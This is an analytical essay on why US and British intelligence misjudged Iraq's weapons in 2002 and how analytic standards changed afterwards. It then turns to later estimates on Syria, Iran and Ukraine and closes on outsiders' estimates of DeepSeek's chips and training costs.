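The CIA's view of the tubes hardened during 2001. According to papers the commission cited, on June 20 the CIA called them "more consistent" with centrifuges but was still considering other uses. In November it acknowledged "divergent views" about them. On December 15 it told senior officials that it believed a shipment was destined for centrifuges. These papers came after Bush took office but well before the public campaign for war, and the last followed the September 11 attacks. The timing counts against the idea that the White House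 demanded the judgment in the fall of 2002, but a more anxious political climate may still have influenced it.

Jervis did not name the agencies exposed to political pressure in his letter, but INR and Air Force intelligence both belonged to departments whose secretaries served in Bush's cabinet, and both dissented. DOE is a partial exception because of what its analyst said.

Jervis compared the weapons judgments with the agencies' judgments about al-Qaeda. The administration plainly wanted intelligence linking Saddam to the group, and Jami Miscik, who headed the CIA's analysts, complained about White House pressure on the subject and threatened to resign. Jervis argued that if pressure determined what the agencies wrote, their views on terrorism should have moved toward the administration's, and "they never did". The CIA also predicted a difficult occupation, which the administration did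 not want to hear.

The political scientist Daniel Nexon objected in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) that officials may resist pressure where they expect to win and give way elsewhere. Pressure could therefore have shaped the weapons judgments despite Miscik's threat. His objection is sound, but it shows only that this was possible. Analysts had little reason to resist on weapons, because most of them already believed that Iraq had them.

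Jervis did concede one kind of politicization. After inspectors returned to Iraq and found nothing, the CIA did not revise its judgments, and he thought analysts who saw that war was inevitable "simply got out of the way". Powers answered that this was the period that mattered, because governments use the agencies' final word.

Powers thought that the size and direction of the error were enough to prove his case. The administration had needed a frightening estimate to persuade Congress, and the CIA had supplied one that was, he claimed, "wrong in every particular". That is an exaggeration, since the agencies were right about Iraq's short-range missiles. He also proposed a rule that the CIA does what the president wants on any issue the president takes seriously, and that friction between them soon ends. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this rule, because under it agreement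 counts as obedience and disagreement as a passing quarrel.

### What other governments believed

Powers denied that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had shared the American view of Iraq's weapons. He cited Germany's warnings about Curveball and a letter in which France's ambassador to Washington denied that there had been proof of a secret program.

He was right about France and probably wrong about Germany. Aldrich (2005), in *Whitehall and the Iraq War*, reports that the French foreign intelligence service had dismissed the threat as a myth as early as 2002, and that the Dutch seem to have been skeptical. But Germany's BND believed that Iraq had such weapons, even though the German government opposed an invasion. The BND could distrust one source and still believe the general claim. Its agreement persuaded some people who had been wavering.

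Aldrich adds that almost all intelligence analysts, including those who had worked with the UN inspectors, thought Iraq kept some capability, but many did not think it threatened Britain or justified a war. War and Decision, the website for a book by Douglas Feith, who ran the Pentagon's policy office, stresses that the intelligence matched the assessments of earlier administrations and foreign services. That is true of the suspicion that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons, but much less true of the claim that it had restarted its nuclear program.

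The wide agreement among intelligence services is good evidence that the White House did not create the belief, since it could not give orders to Germany's BND. It is much weaker evidence that the belief was well founded. The commission warned that services often exchange reports without naming the sources, so several can rely on the same person and treat one another's conclusions as confirmation. For example, Germany supplied Curveball's reports, so its views and the American judgment on biological weapons were not fully independent.

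### The British dossier

Prime Minister Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, using assessments from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws together British intelligence for ministers. Aldrich concludes that Blair's publicity staff removed the analysts' caveats but did not significantly change the basic story. A parliamentary committee cleared Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, of trying to improperly influence the text.

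Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004. According to The National Archives' *Butler Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, its terms of reference covered how the government had gathered, evaluated and used the intelligence. RFE/RL reported that Butler called the dossier's omission of the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence a "serious weakness". Readers might have concluded that the information was fuller and firmer than it was. He also criticized the prominence of a claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

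The review also found that when ministers began considering military action in March 2002, the intelligence was not robust enough to show that Iraq was breaking UN resolutions (Cordon, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*). So in Britain, too, the government's interest in war came before a strong intelligence case for it. Blair told the House of Commons that he fully accepted the review's conclusions (Hansard, 2004). Butler blamed no individual and called the matter "a collective operation" (quoted in *What the Butler Committee Saw*). Aldrich thought that officials had steered the review away from how intelligence affected the government's highest decisions.

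A later, much broader inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, reported in July 2016. It concluded that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that its intelligence had not established his claims beyond doubt.

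The British case is easier to interpret than the American one. The committee's assessments contained warnings that the dossier lacked, so the exaggeration entered largely when the government prepared the intelligence for the public. In Washington, the drafters of the classified estimate had already left many of the warnings out of its key judgments.

### What officials told the public

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) took up the question the committee had postponed, concentrating on five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell. Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, described the results to the Senate in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Congressional Record, 2008). He said that many statements had matched the intelligence, even though it was flawed, but that officials had often spoken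 with more certainty than the agencies and left out the agencies' disagreements.

| Claim | Who made it | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had trained the group to use weapons | Bush and Powell | Intelligence did not substantiate it |
| Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons for attacks on the United States | Bush and Cheney | Available intelligence contradicted it |
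| Iraq was producing chemical weapons (statements made before the NIE) | Bush and Cheney | They left out the agencies' doubts that production was under way |
| Iraq had weapons facilities too deep underground for conventional airstrikes | Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense | Intelligence did not substantiate it |
| Mohamed Atta, a September 11 hijacker, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague | Cheney | The agencies had not confirmed it |

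According to a passage of the report quoted by the Senate Democratic Caucus, some agencies thought before the NIE that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, while others disagreed or doubted the evidence. Officials who spoke with certainty in the summer of 2002 were therefore claiming more than the agencies had collectively concluded.

The committee adopted the report 10 to 5, with at least two Republicans in favor, since Democrats held only eight seats. Rockefeller's language in the Senate was harsher than a comparison of texts can justify, because the committee made no judgment about why officials made claims the intelligence did not support. The committee also chose not to examine statements by members of Congress.

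Rockefeller also reported that officials had pressed analysts to support links between Iraq and the September 11 terrorists. In 2002 the Pentagon's policy office tried to shape the CIA's work on the subject and, when that failed, wrote its own analysis. The Defense Department's inspector general later called the office's circulation of that analysis inappropriate. So officials did press analysts, but the documented cases concern terrorism, where the CIA largely resisted the pressure.

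### The error, the overconfidence and the war

Politics probably had little to do with the basic error. Pillar himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that without politicization he would have expected analysts to phrase and emphasize some things differently, but not to reach fundamentally different judgments about the weapons. His disagreement with Jervis therefore mostly concerns the analysts' confidence.

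The case for political influence is stronger for the unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. The White House asked the National Intelligence Council for it in May 2002, four months before the senators asked for an estimate, and the council worked on the two documents in parallel. When its staff tried to bring them into line, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the paper's key judgments, which made inferences sound like facts. The commission attributed this to the unusual process, and nobody has shown that the White House asked for firmer wording. But the request fits Rovner's account of leaders who want intelligence that helps them sell a policy, and it contributed to the false certainty whether or not anyone intended that. Poor habits within the agencies also contributed, and interviews with analysts cannot separate the two influences. A record of who asked for each change to the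 drafts, and why, would be a better test.

The agencies' mistakes probably did not cause the decision to invade. A review that the CIA published found that the agencies' analysis of how Iraq would fare after Saddam had been largely accurate but had "little or no impact" on policy. If Bush had been relying on the agencies, their warnings about postwar Iraq should have mattered too. In an article that Duck of Minerva quotes, Pillar noted that the administration had not asked for the weapons estimate, that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read all of it at the time, and that the public campaign for war was already under way. According to Aldrich, leaked British documents suggest that war already seemed certain by July 23, 2002, more than two months before the estimate.

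The intelligence mattered more for winning consent. The Carnegie Endowment called the estimate the primary basis on which Congress authorized the war. Yet Pillar, citing staff who kept the copies, wrote that only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at the estimate before voting. Most members must have relied on briefings, officials' speeches and the unclassified paper, so they probably did not see the doubts and dissents in the classified text.

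## Whether better analysis would have reached the right answer

Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that political pressure had not caused the error and that better analysis would not have prevented it. He thought sound methods would have made the judgments "less certain" but not fundamentally different. In his view, the agencies should have said that Iraq probably had active weapons programs and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons, and that they were inferring this mostly from Iraq's past behavior. He did not think any responsible analyst could have concluded that the programs were over.

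### Why the wrong answer was the plausible one

Analysts interpret a new report using what they already know about a country. In his speech to the Security Council, Powell quoted intercepted orders to Iraqi bases to remove traces of banned weapons. Jervis pointed out that if the same words had come from Canadian officers, listeners would have drawn a very different conclusion, and rightly. Scientists do something similar when they throw out a measurement that contradicts a well-tested law. This habit usually gives the right answer, though it fails when a country behaves strangely. An analyst who kept preferring unlikely explanations would be wrong more often.

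Jervis thought Iraq was such a country, and that an analyst who had guessed the truth would have persuaded nobody. For example, Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. He contrasted Iraq with Egypt, whose 1973 attack on Israel also surprised American and Israeli intelligence. An analyst could have worked out, with difficulty, that Egypt's president wanted a limited war to force negotiations. Saddam's reasoning was hard to follow even after the war, when investigators had his officials in custody.

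Pollack (2004), in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, describes a meeting he attended in Washington in the late spring of 2002 with nearly twenty former UNSCOM inspectors. Someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did. Pollack had advised the Clinton White House on Iraq and published a book in 2002 arguing for an invasion, so he had a reason to stress how many others had been wrong. The inspectors' agreement shows that people with no need to please the administration found the claim plausible. But it was weak evidence that the plant existed, because UNSCOM had left Iraq more than three years earlier and the IAEA had been responsible for the nuclear inspections.

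Jervis (2017) argued in *The mother of all post-mortems* that if Iraq had turned out to have active programs, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had exaggerated the reliability of their sources. This is a good reason not to infer bad reasoning from a bad result, but it does not excuse the mistakes over the tubes, Curveball and the Niger documents, which people inside the government pointed out before the war.

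### How much less wrong

The WMD Commission thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know. It did not claim that good analysts would have found the truth, and in *Case Study* it conceded that even a source close to one of Saddam's confidants would have left doubts.

Jervis also wanted candor, so the disagreement is about how much the conclusions would have changed. His account of the separate programs suggests a larger change than his summary does. He thought that one CIA analyst's reading of the tubes had largely determined the nuclear judgment. With someone else in that job, he wrote, the agencies would probably have come close to INR's position that the evidence neither ruled out a revived program nor supported the conclusion that there was one. Without Curveball, they would almost certainly have said that Iraq was seeking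 the ability to make biological weapons and that they could say little about stocks.

The table applies this to the three programs. Jervis did not work out the chemical weapons case separately, so its entry is an inference from the evidence the agencies had.

| Program | The NIE's judgment | What careful analysts could have written | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding it | We cannot show that Iraq has started, or rule it out | Small |
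| Biological | Iraq has weapons | Iraq probably wants the ability to make them; we know little about stocks | Moderate |
| Chemical | Iraq has weapons and is making more | Iraq probably kept some old weapons; we have no good evidence of new production | Moderate, since Iraq had destroyed its stocks |

"We cannot show that Iraq has started rebuilding its nuclear program" is a different conclusion from "Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program", and hearing it could have changed a member of Congress's vote. Jervis's argument is much stronger for chemical weapons. Iraq had used them, had hidden some after 1991 and could not prove that it had destroyed them, so it was fair to say that Iraq "probably" had them even without the pictures of trucks.

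Jervis also thought that analysts had neglected the absence of evidence they should have expected to see if Iraq had the weapons programs. Besides the missing orders for other centrifuge parts, they saw no sign of the safety precautions that mobile plants full of dangerous organisms would have needed. The CIA had tried hard to reach Iraqi scientists abroad, and some inside Iraq, but learned little. The agencies did not discuss this absence of evidence in the NIE.

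Collectors made the problem worse by asking for evidence of weapons, because a collector who asks only what Iraq is hiding will seldom report that a well-placed person saw nothing. When British intelligence heard early reports of a new German weapon during the Second World War, it phrased its questions to other agents neutrally so that they could not tell what answer London expected. The CIA apparently took no such precaution over Iraq.

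### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

The best chance to correct the estimate came after the agencies had finished it. Inspectors worked in Iraq from November 27, 2002, to March 17, 2003. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA's teams entered more than 1,600 buildings and visited 27 sites that were new to them.

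These searches were harder to evade than those of the 1990s. UNMOVIC (2003) reported in February that it had given no notice of any inspection, had received prompt access in virtually all cases, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where its teams were going. The IAEA reported in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that it got into every place it asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. But only two of the 17 people the IAEA interviewed at places of its choosing agreed to talk without an Iraqi observer or a tape recorder.

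On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program. His statement, published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, covered most of the signs the American agencies had relied on. The last row of the table comes from the IAEA's April report.

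| Sign cited by US agencies | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes | No evidence of any purpose but rockets. Iraq was "highly unlikely" to have managed the redesign that centrifuges would need |
| Magnets | Iraq had used earlier purchases in missile guidance, machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. None of those it declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing |
| New or rebuilt buildings in satellite images | No indication of nuclear work |
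| Uranium from Africa | The Niger documents were not authentic, and there was no indication of attempts to import uranium since 1990 |
| Reassembled scientists | Less than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked at the successor company |

DOE had rejected the tubes as evidence and based its vote on the other signs, so this report weakened its case as well as the CIA's. The report did not settle the question, because the IAEA was still examining a planned magnet factory, and in April it said it had run out of time to finish its review. It had asked governments for information that inspectors could act on, but what they provided remained limited.

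UNMOVIC reported less about biological and chemical weapons, but its chairman, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council (2003) in June that it too had found no evidence of continued or resumed programs. That month he told the BBC that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites intelligence services had suggested, and had found no weapons of mass destruction at any of the sites. His teams were able to find banned items, including a small number of empty chemical warheads, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 al-Samoud missiles that exceeded the range limit.

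The teams did not visit every suspected site. Britain's Butler review found that they had time to follow up only about half of the British leads, and the United States may not have shared everything it had. The teams also failed to shorten the list of old weapons that Iraq could not account for. Blix said such items might still exist, but it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they did merely because they were unaccounted for, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

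### How far the inspections should have moved belief

The inspections provided stronger evidence about some claims than others, because some things are easier to hide. A plant with thousands of centrifuges needs a large building, a steady power supply and many specialists, while a few hundred old shells fit in a bunker or a pit.

The table uses invented numbers for an analyst who starts out believing all three claims. It treats the whole campaign as one search, with an assumed 95% chance that inspectors would find nothing suspicious if a claim were false.

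| Claim | Belief in October 2002 | Chance that the inspections would miss it | Belief in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Iraq is making chemical agent and has a large new stock | 80% | 40% | 63% |
| Iraq has kept some old chemical weapons | 90% | 80% | 88% |

For the nuclear claim, the calculation is (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.50 = 24%. An analyst who distrusted the inspectors might give them only an even chance of detecting a nuclear program. Her estimate would still fall to about 44%, so she could no longer have written that Iraq was probably rebuilding its program.

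Jervis's counterfactual therefore depends on the date. In October 2002 a careful analyst could still have thought that Iraq probably had some banned weapons and perhaps some active programs. By March 2003 she should have dropped the nuclear claim and doubted the large chemical stockpile, while still suspecting that Iraq had old munitions. Her view would have been much less frightening than the administration's, though still not the full truth.

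More inspections would have helped further. Blix told the Security Council on March 7 that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "months", according to the United Nations. Jervis thought that no number of inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed. He is right, but a decision about war did not require certainty, and more searches that found nothing would have further lowered the probability of a large program.

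The agencies did not revise their estimate. Jervis suggested that analysts stepped aside once they saw war coming, though he called this a conjecture. In support he quoted a supervisor's reply to an official who had questioned Curveball's reliability: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". It is also unclear how much detail the inspectors passed to the CIA, but ElBaradei gave his conclusions in public, and the agencies could have asked for the rest.

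### What the agencies changed

In December 2004, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, a job previously held by the head of the CIA. Most of the reforms that matter here are smaller rules about how analysts handle reports and write their judgments.

The WMD Commission blamed the survival of a known fabricator's claims partly on the lack of any uniform requirement to recall or reissue a bad report. Attaching a warning to the original report alerts the next analyst who opens it, but papers that have already used the report can be found only if they list their sources. In 2007 the office of the new Director of National Intelligence issued a directive requiring analysts to cite the reports behind their judgments and describe the sources' strengths and weaknesses.

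The same year, the office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in all the agencies. Several of its requirements address faults in the Iraq estimate.

| What analysts must do | The fault in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of their sources | They called Curveball "credible" without saying that nobody had vetted him |
| Explain how uncertain a judgment is, and why | "High confidence" could mean strong evidence or only strong belief |
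| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | They wrote that Iraq "has" weapons when they only inferred it |
| Consider alternative explanations | Nobody wrote up the possibility that Iraq had disarmed |
| Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones | They raised the chemical stockpile without a new measurement of its size |

A 2015 revision also assigned probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80%) and "very likely" (80 to 95%). Analysts must keep these terms separate from their level of confidence, which reflects the quality of their information and reasoning. An analyst can judge a claim very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because she has few sources.

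These rules would have made the Iraq estimate more honest, but they could not have supplied the missing information. An analyst who followed them all might still have written that Iraq likely had chemical weapons. Analysts can also easily satisfy a requirement to consider alternatives by adding a paragraph that nobody takes seriously.

The same problem affects devil's advocates, whom managers appoint to argue against the prevailing view. Jervis noted in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) that Israeli intelligence had used such a team, but its arguments had not persuaded anyone. He also cited a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, in which groups produced more and better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone only played the part. Colleagues can discount a devil's advocate because they know he is doing a job. On Iraq, the agencies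 had real dissenters on the tubes and the drones, and listening to them would have taken less effort than appointing artificial ones.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed a more systematic method and described it in a 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. His analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favorite answer. It works as follows:

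1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that should have happened but did not.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking whether that item fits each explanation.
4. Remove items that fit every explanation, because they cannot help to choose between them, and reconsider the list of explanations.
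5. Compare the explanations by the evidence against them. The leading one is the one with the least against it, not the most in its favor.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two items that might be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including those that seem less likely.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

For Iraq in March 2003, a short version of the table might look like this.

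| Evidence | Active programs | Old weapons only | No weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in Iraq's accounts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Purchases through front companies | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s | Fits | Fits | Fits, if Iraq was protecting other secrets |
| No large orders for other centrifuge parts | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Nothing found at suspected production sites | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

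Removing the first three rows removes much of the evidence that made the agencies so confident. The remaining two are evidence against active programs, but they cannot show whether Iraq still had old weapons or had none.

An analyst who believed that Iraq could hide anything would have written "fits" in the two cells that say "does not fit". The table would then no longer have distinguished between the explanations, and she would have kept her original belief. ACH makes such a choice visible, so a colleague can challenge it, but she still has to make it herself. The method also ignores how likely each explanation was at the start, and counting misfits gives a mild surprise the same weight as a near impossibility. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, a paper in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, objects more generally to methods that try to eliminate uncertainty, because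 they can make estimates less accurate and less clear.

### Does the method work?

In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published one of the few controlled tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated, then coded the analysts' written reasoning. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that ACH reduced the tendency to favor a preferred answer, and signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

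In a related 2018 comparison by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, analysts who had just learned ACH were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining several analysts' answers helped much more than the training, cutting the average error by 61%.

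In 2020 Karvetski and Mandel made the task more like real intelligence work by using evidence from sources of varying reliability. Their 227 participants judged two hypotheses in each of six cases. ACH did not make people's probabilities more consistent with one another on any of several tests. Those who used it also tended to weigh evidence by how well it fitted one hypothesis without properly considering the other, which is the mistake the method is supposed to prevent.

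These results are a good reason not to treat ACH as a guarantee of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about how it would have worked on Iraq, because the experiments were short and, in the 2020 study, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. The main benefit in 2002 might have come from the first step, listing the hypotheses, which would have made someone write "no weapons" at the top of a column.

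Averaging the analysts' judgments would not have corrected the estimate either. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from one analyst to the next, such as careless arithmetic. Most analysts of Iraq started from the same belief and relied on several of the same bad reports, so the average would have contained the same error.

### Correcting too far

A false alarm can also lead agencies to miss a real threat. They had missed one in the 1940s. Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* recounts that the CIA was so sure the Soviet Union lacked uranium that it overlooked signs of large-scale enrichment. For years Western governments also failed to detect Albania's chemical weapons and the biological weapons work that Moscow continued after signing a treaty against it. If analysts had taken a lack of evidence as proof that there was no weapons program, they would have been wrong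 in all these cases.

Excessive caution can make intelligence less informative even when nobody misses a weapon. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between events that would happen and those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence. They expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on the questions that mattered most to policy. The study covers only Canadian reports, so it cannot show that American analysts behaved the same way after Iraq.

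In 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert. American officials later said they had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and no work on bombs. Yet they thought the reactor was unsuited to generating electricity or to research, which left few purposes besides weapons.

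President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Israel's prime minister he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons program. Israel bombed the building in Syria that September. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agencies were candid about the gap in their evidence, as the Iraq inquiries had asked. But readers can easily take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", and a weapons purpose was probably the best explanation for the reactor. The agencies would have been clearer if they had stated the likelihood separately from their confidence.

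In December 2007, U.S. intelligence agencies published the key judgments of a November estimate on Iran. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, although two years earlier they had been highly confident that it was determined to build such weapons. The new estimate began by explaining how the preparation of estimates had changed since the Iraq failure. Agencies that collected intelligence now had to formally assess the sources behind critical judgments, and the estimate defined its terms for likelihood and confidence.

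The judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, that some activities continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of them after 2009. The presentation was less successful. Only a footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, usually the hardest part of making a bomb, so readers of the opening sentence could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

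American and British agencies warned for months that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and on February 18, 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The invasion began six days later. Some allies had doubted the warnings, partly because they remembered Iraq. The head of France's armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much damage that it would choose another option. The French had assumed that a leader would not do something so harmful to himself, which is the kind of inference that failed in Iraq.

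The American agencies correctly judged Putin's intentions but misjudged the military outcome. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. That March, Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a "bad assessment". The agencies had good information about Russia's plans, but it gave them little insight into how the Ukrainians would respond.

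In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that U.S. intelligence agencies still judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By mid-May, according to the IAEA, Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the way to the level usually used in bombs.

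Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons. President Donald Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony, saying he thought Iran had been very close to having a bomb. She then said Iran could finish building one within weeks to months if it decided to. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

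Much of this dispute came from confusing Iran's ability to make bomb material quickly with a decision to build a bomb. The ability was well established, because inspectors had measured Iran's uranium. The public had heard Israel claim that Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb and the American agencies deny it, but had not seen the evidence behind either position. In 2002 officials had treated tubes that could be used in centrifuges as proof of an Iraqi nuclear program. The uranium was far better evidence of capability than the tubes had been, but it could not by itself show that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

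## Judging a rival state's AI capabilities from outside

Chinese companies publish many of their best AI models for anyone to download, so a foreign agency can test part of China's AI capability directly. In 2002, US agencies could test little from Iraq besides the aluminum tubes. A foreign agency still has to infer the rest of China's capability, including any model that a company or an army keeps private, from purchases, satellite pictures, documents and informants.

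### What outsiders can see

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical values, called weights, until its answers improve. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, usually from thousands of specialized chips. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts which GPUs Nvidia may sell to China.

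| Sign | What an outsider can learn | What it would look like without a secret program |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much compute a country or company has | Much the same, since cloud firms, universities and hedge funds buy the same chips |
| Smuggling | Somebody wants chips that the rules forbid | Much the same, since ordinary companies want better chips too |
| Data centers and their power use | Where large sites are and how big they are | The same buildings, serving commercial customers |
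| Released models | The least that a developer can do | The same models |
| Publications | Methods, and sometimes the number of chips and hours | Similar papers, though companies also go quiet for commercial reasons |
| Staff and job advertisements | Which organizations are growing, and what they promise recruits | Similar hiring |
| Spies, leaks and defectors | Plans and unreleased models | No true reports of a program, but possibly false ones |

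Nearly all of these signs are dual-use. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, bought thousands of GPUs for trading before it created the AI company DeepSeek, and the two still share them. Evading export controls is also weaker evidence than it seems. Iraq used front companies for ordinary goods as well as suspicious ones, and a Chinese firm that wants a banned chip has to hide the purchase whether it is building a chatbot or a weapon. Outsiders can sometimes trace who obtained a chip, as in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), but such records seldom show what the buyer did with it.

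Sales figures are ambiguous too. When American lawmakers asked Nvidia whether its chips were reaching China through other Asian countries, the company replied that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the chips went elsewhere but not to China (Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*). Nvidia had a commercial interest in this answer, and the revenue figures would be the same whether or not it was true.

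A sign is more useful when ordinary activity would rarely produce it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. A single AI company's silence today is much weaker evidence, because companies often keep their methods secret from competitors.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

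DeepSeek shook stock markets in early 2025 with models that rivaled some of the best American ones. Many people believed the company had built them for about $6 million. That number came from the technical report on its V3 model, in which DeepSeek (2024) multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

About 96% of those hours went into pre-training, the main stage, when the model learns from a huge body of text. The rest went into teaching it to handle longer documents and a brief final stage that shaped its behavior. The company used 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China with slower connections than its H100. The company said the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers missed or ignored this.

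Outsiders could partly check the hours DeepSeek reported. Anyone can read the model's size from its published weights, and the company said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to estimate about 2.5 million hours, 10% below the company's figure. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, compared the amount of text with the chips' capacity and also found the hours plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute, multiplied DeepSeek's reported hours per trillion tokens by its reported number of tokens and got about $5.3 million for pre-training. Because both of those figures came from DeepSeek, this calculation checked the company's arithmetic but could not show whether the figures were true.

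All three calculations relied on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text. If DeepSeek had used twice as much, it would have needed about twice the hours. The claimed amount roughly fits a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter (model weight), which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of this size. So $5.6 million is a plausible price for the final run, but no outsider has audited the figure.

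### One estimate behind several chip counts

The cost of one training run does not show how many chips a company has. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, head of the American firm Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Asia Times noted that he gave no evidence. Stratechery guessed that he was referring to a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which said DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". The Hopper generation includes the H100, but also the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

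On January 31, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) corrected the claim in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hoppers, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The $5.6 million is consistent with these estimates because it covers only the rent for a single training run. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek could have finished V3's training in about 12 days and used the chips for experiments the rest of the time.

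In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. The committee took that number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025). The breakdown shows the earlier estimate of 50,000 Hoppers plus 10,000 older chips.

| Chip | Number attributed to DeepSeek | Could it have bought them legally? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes. High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the restrictions |
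| H100 | 10,000 | Not in China without a license |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when SemiAnalysis made its estimate |

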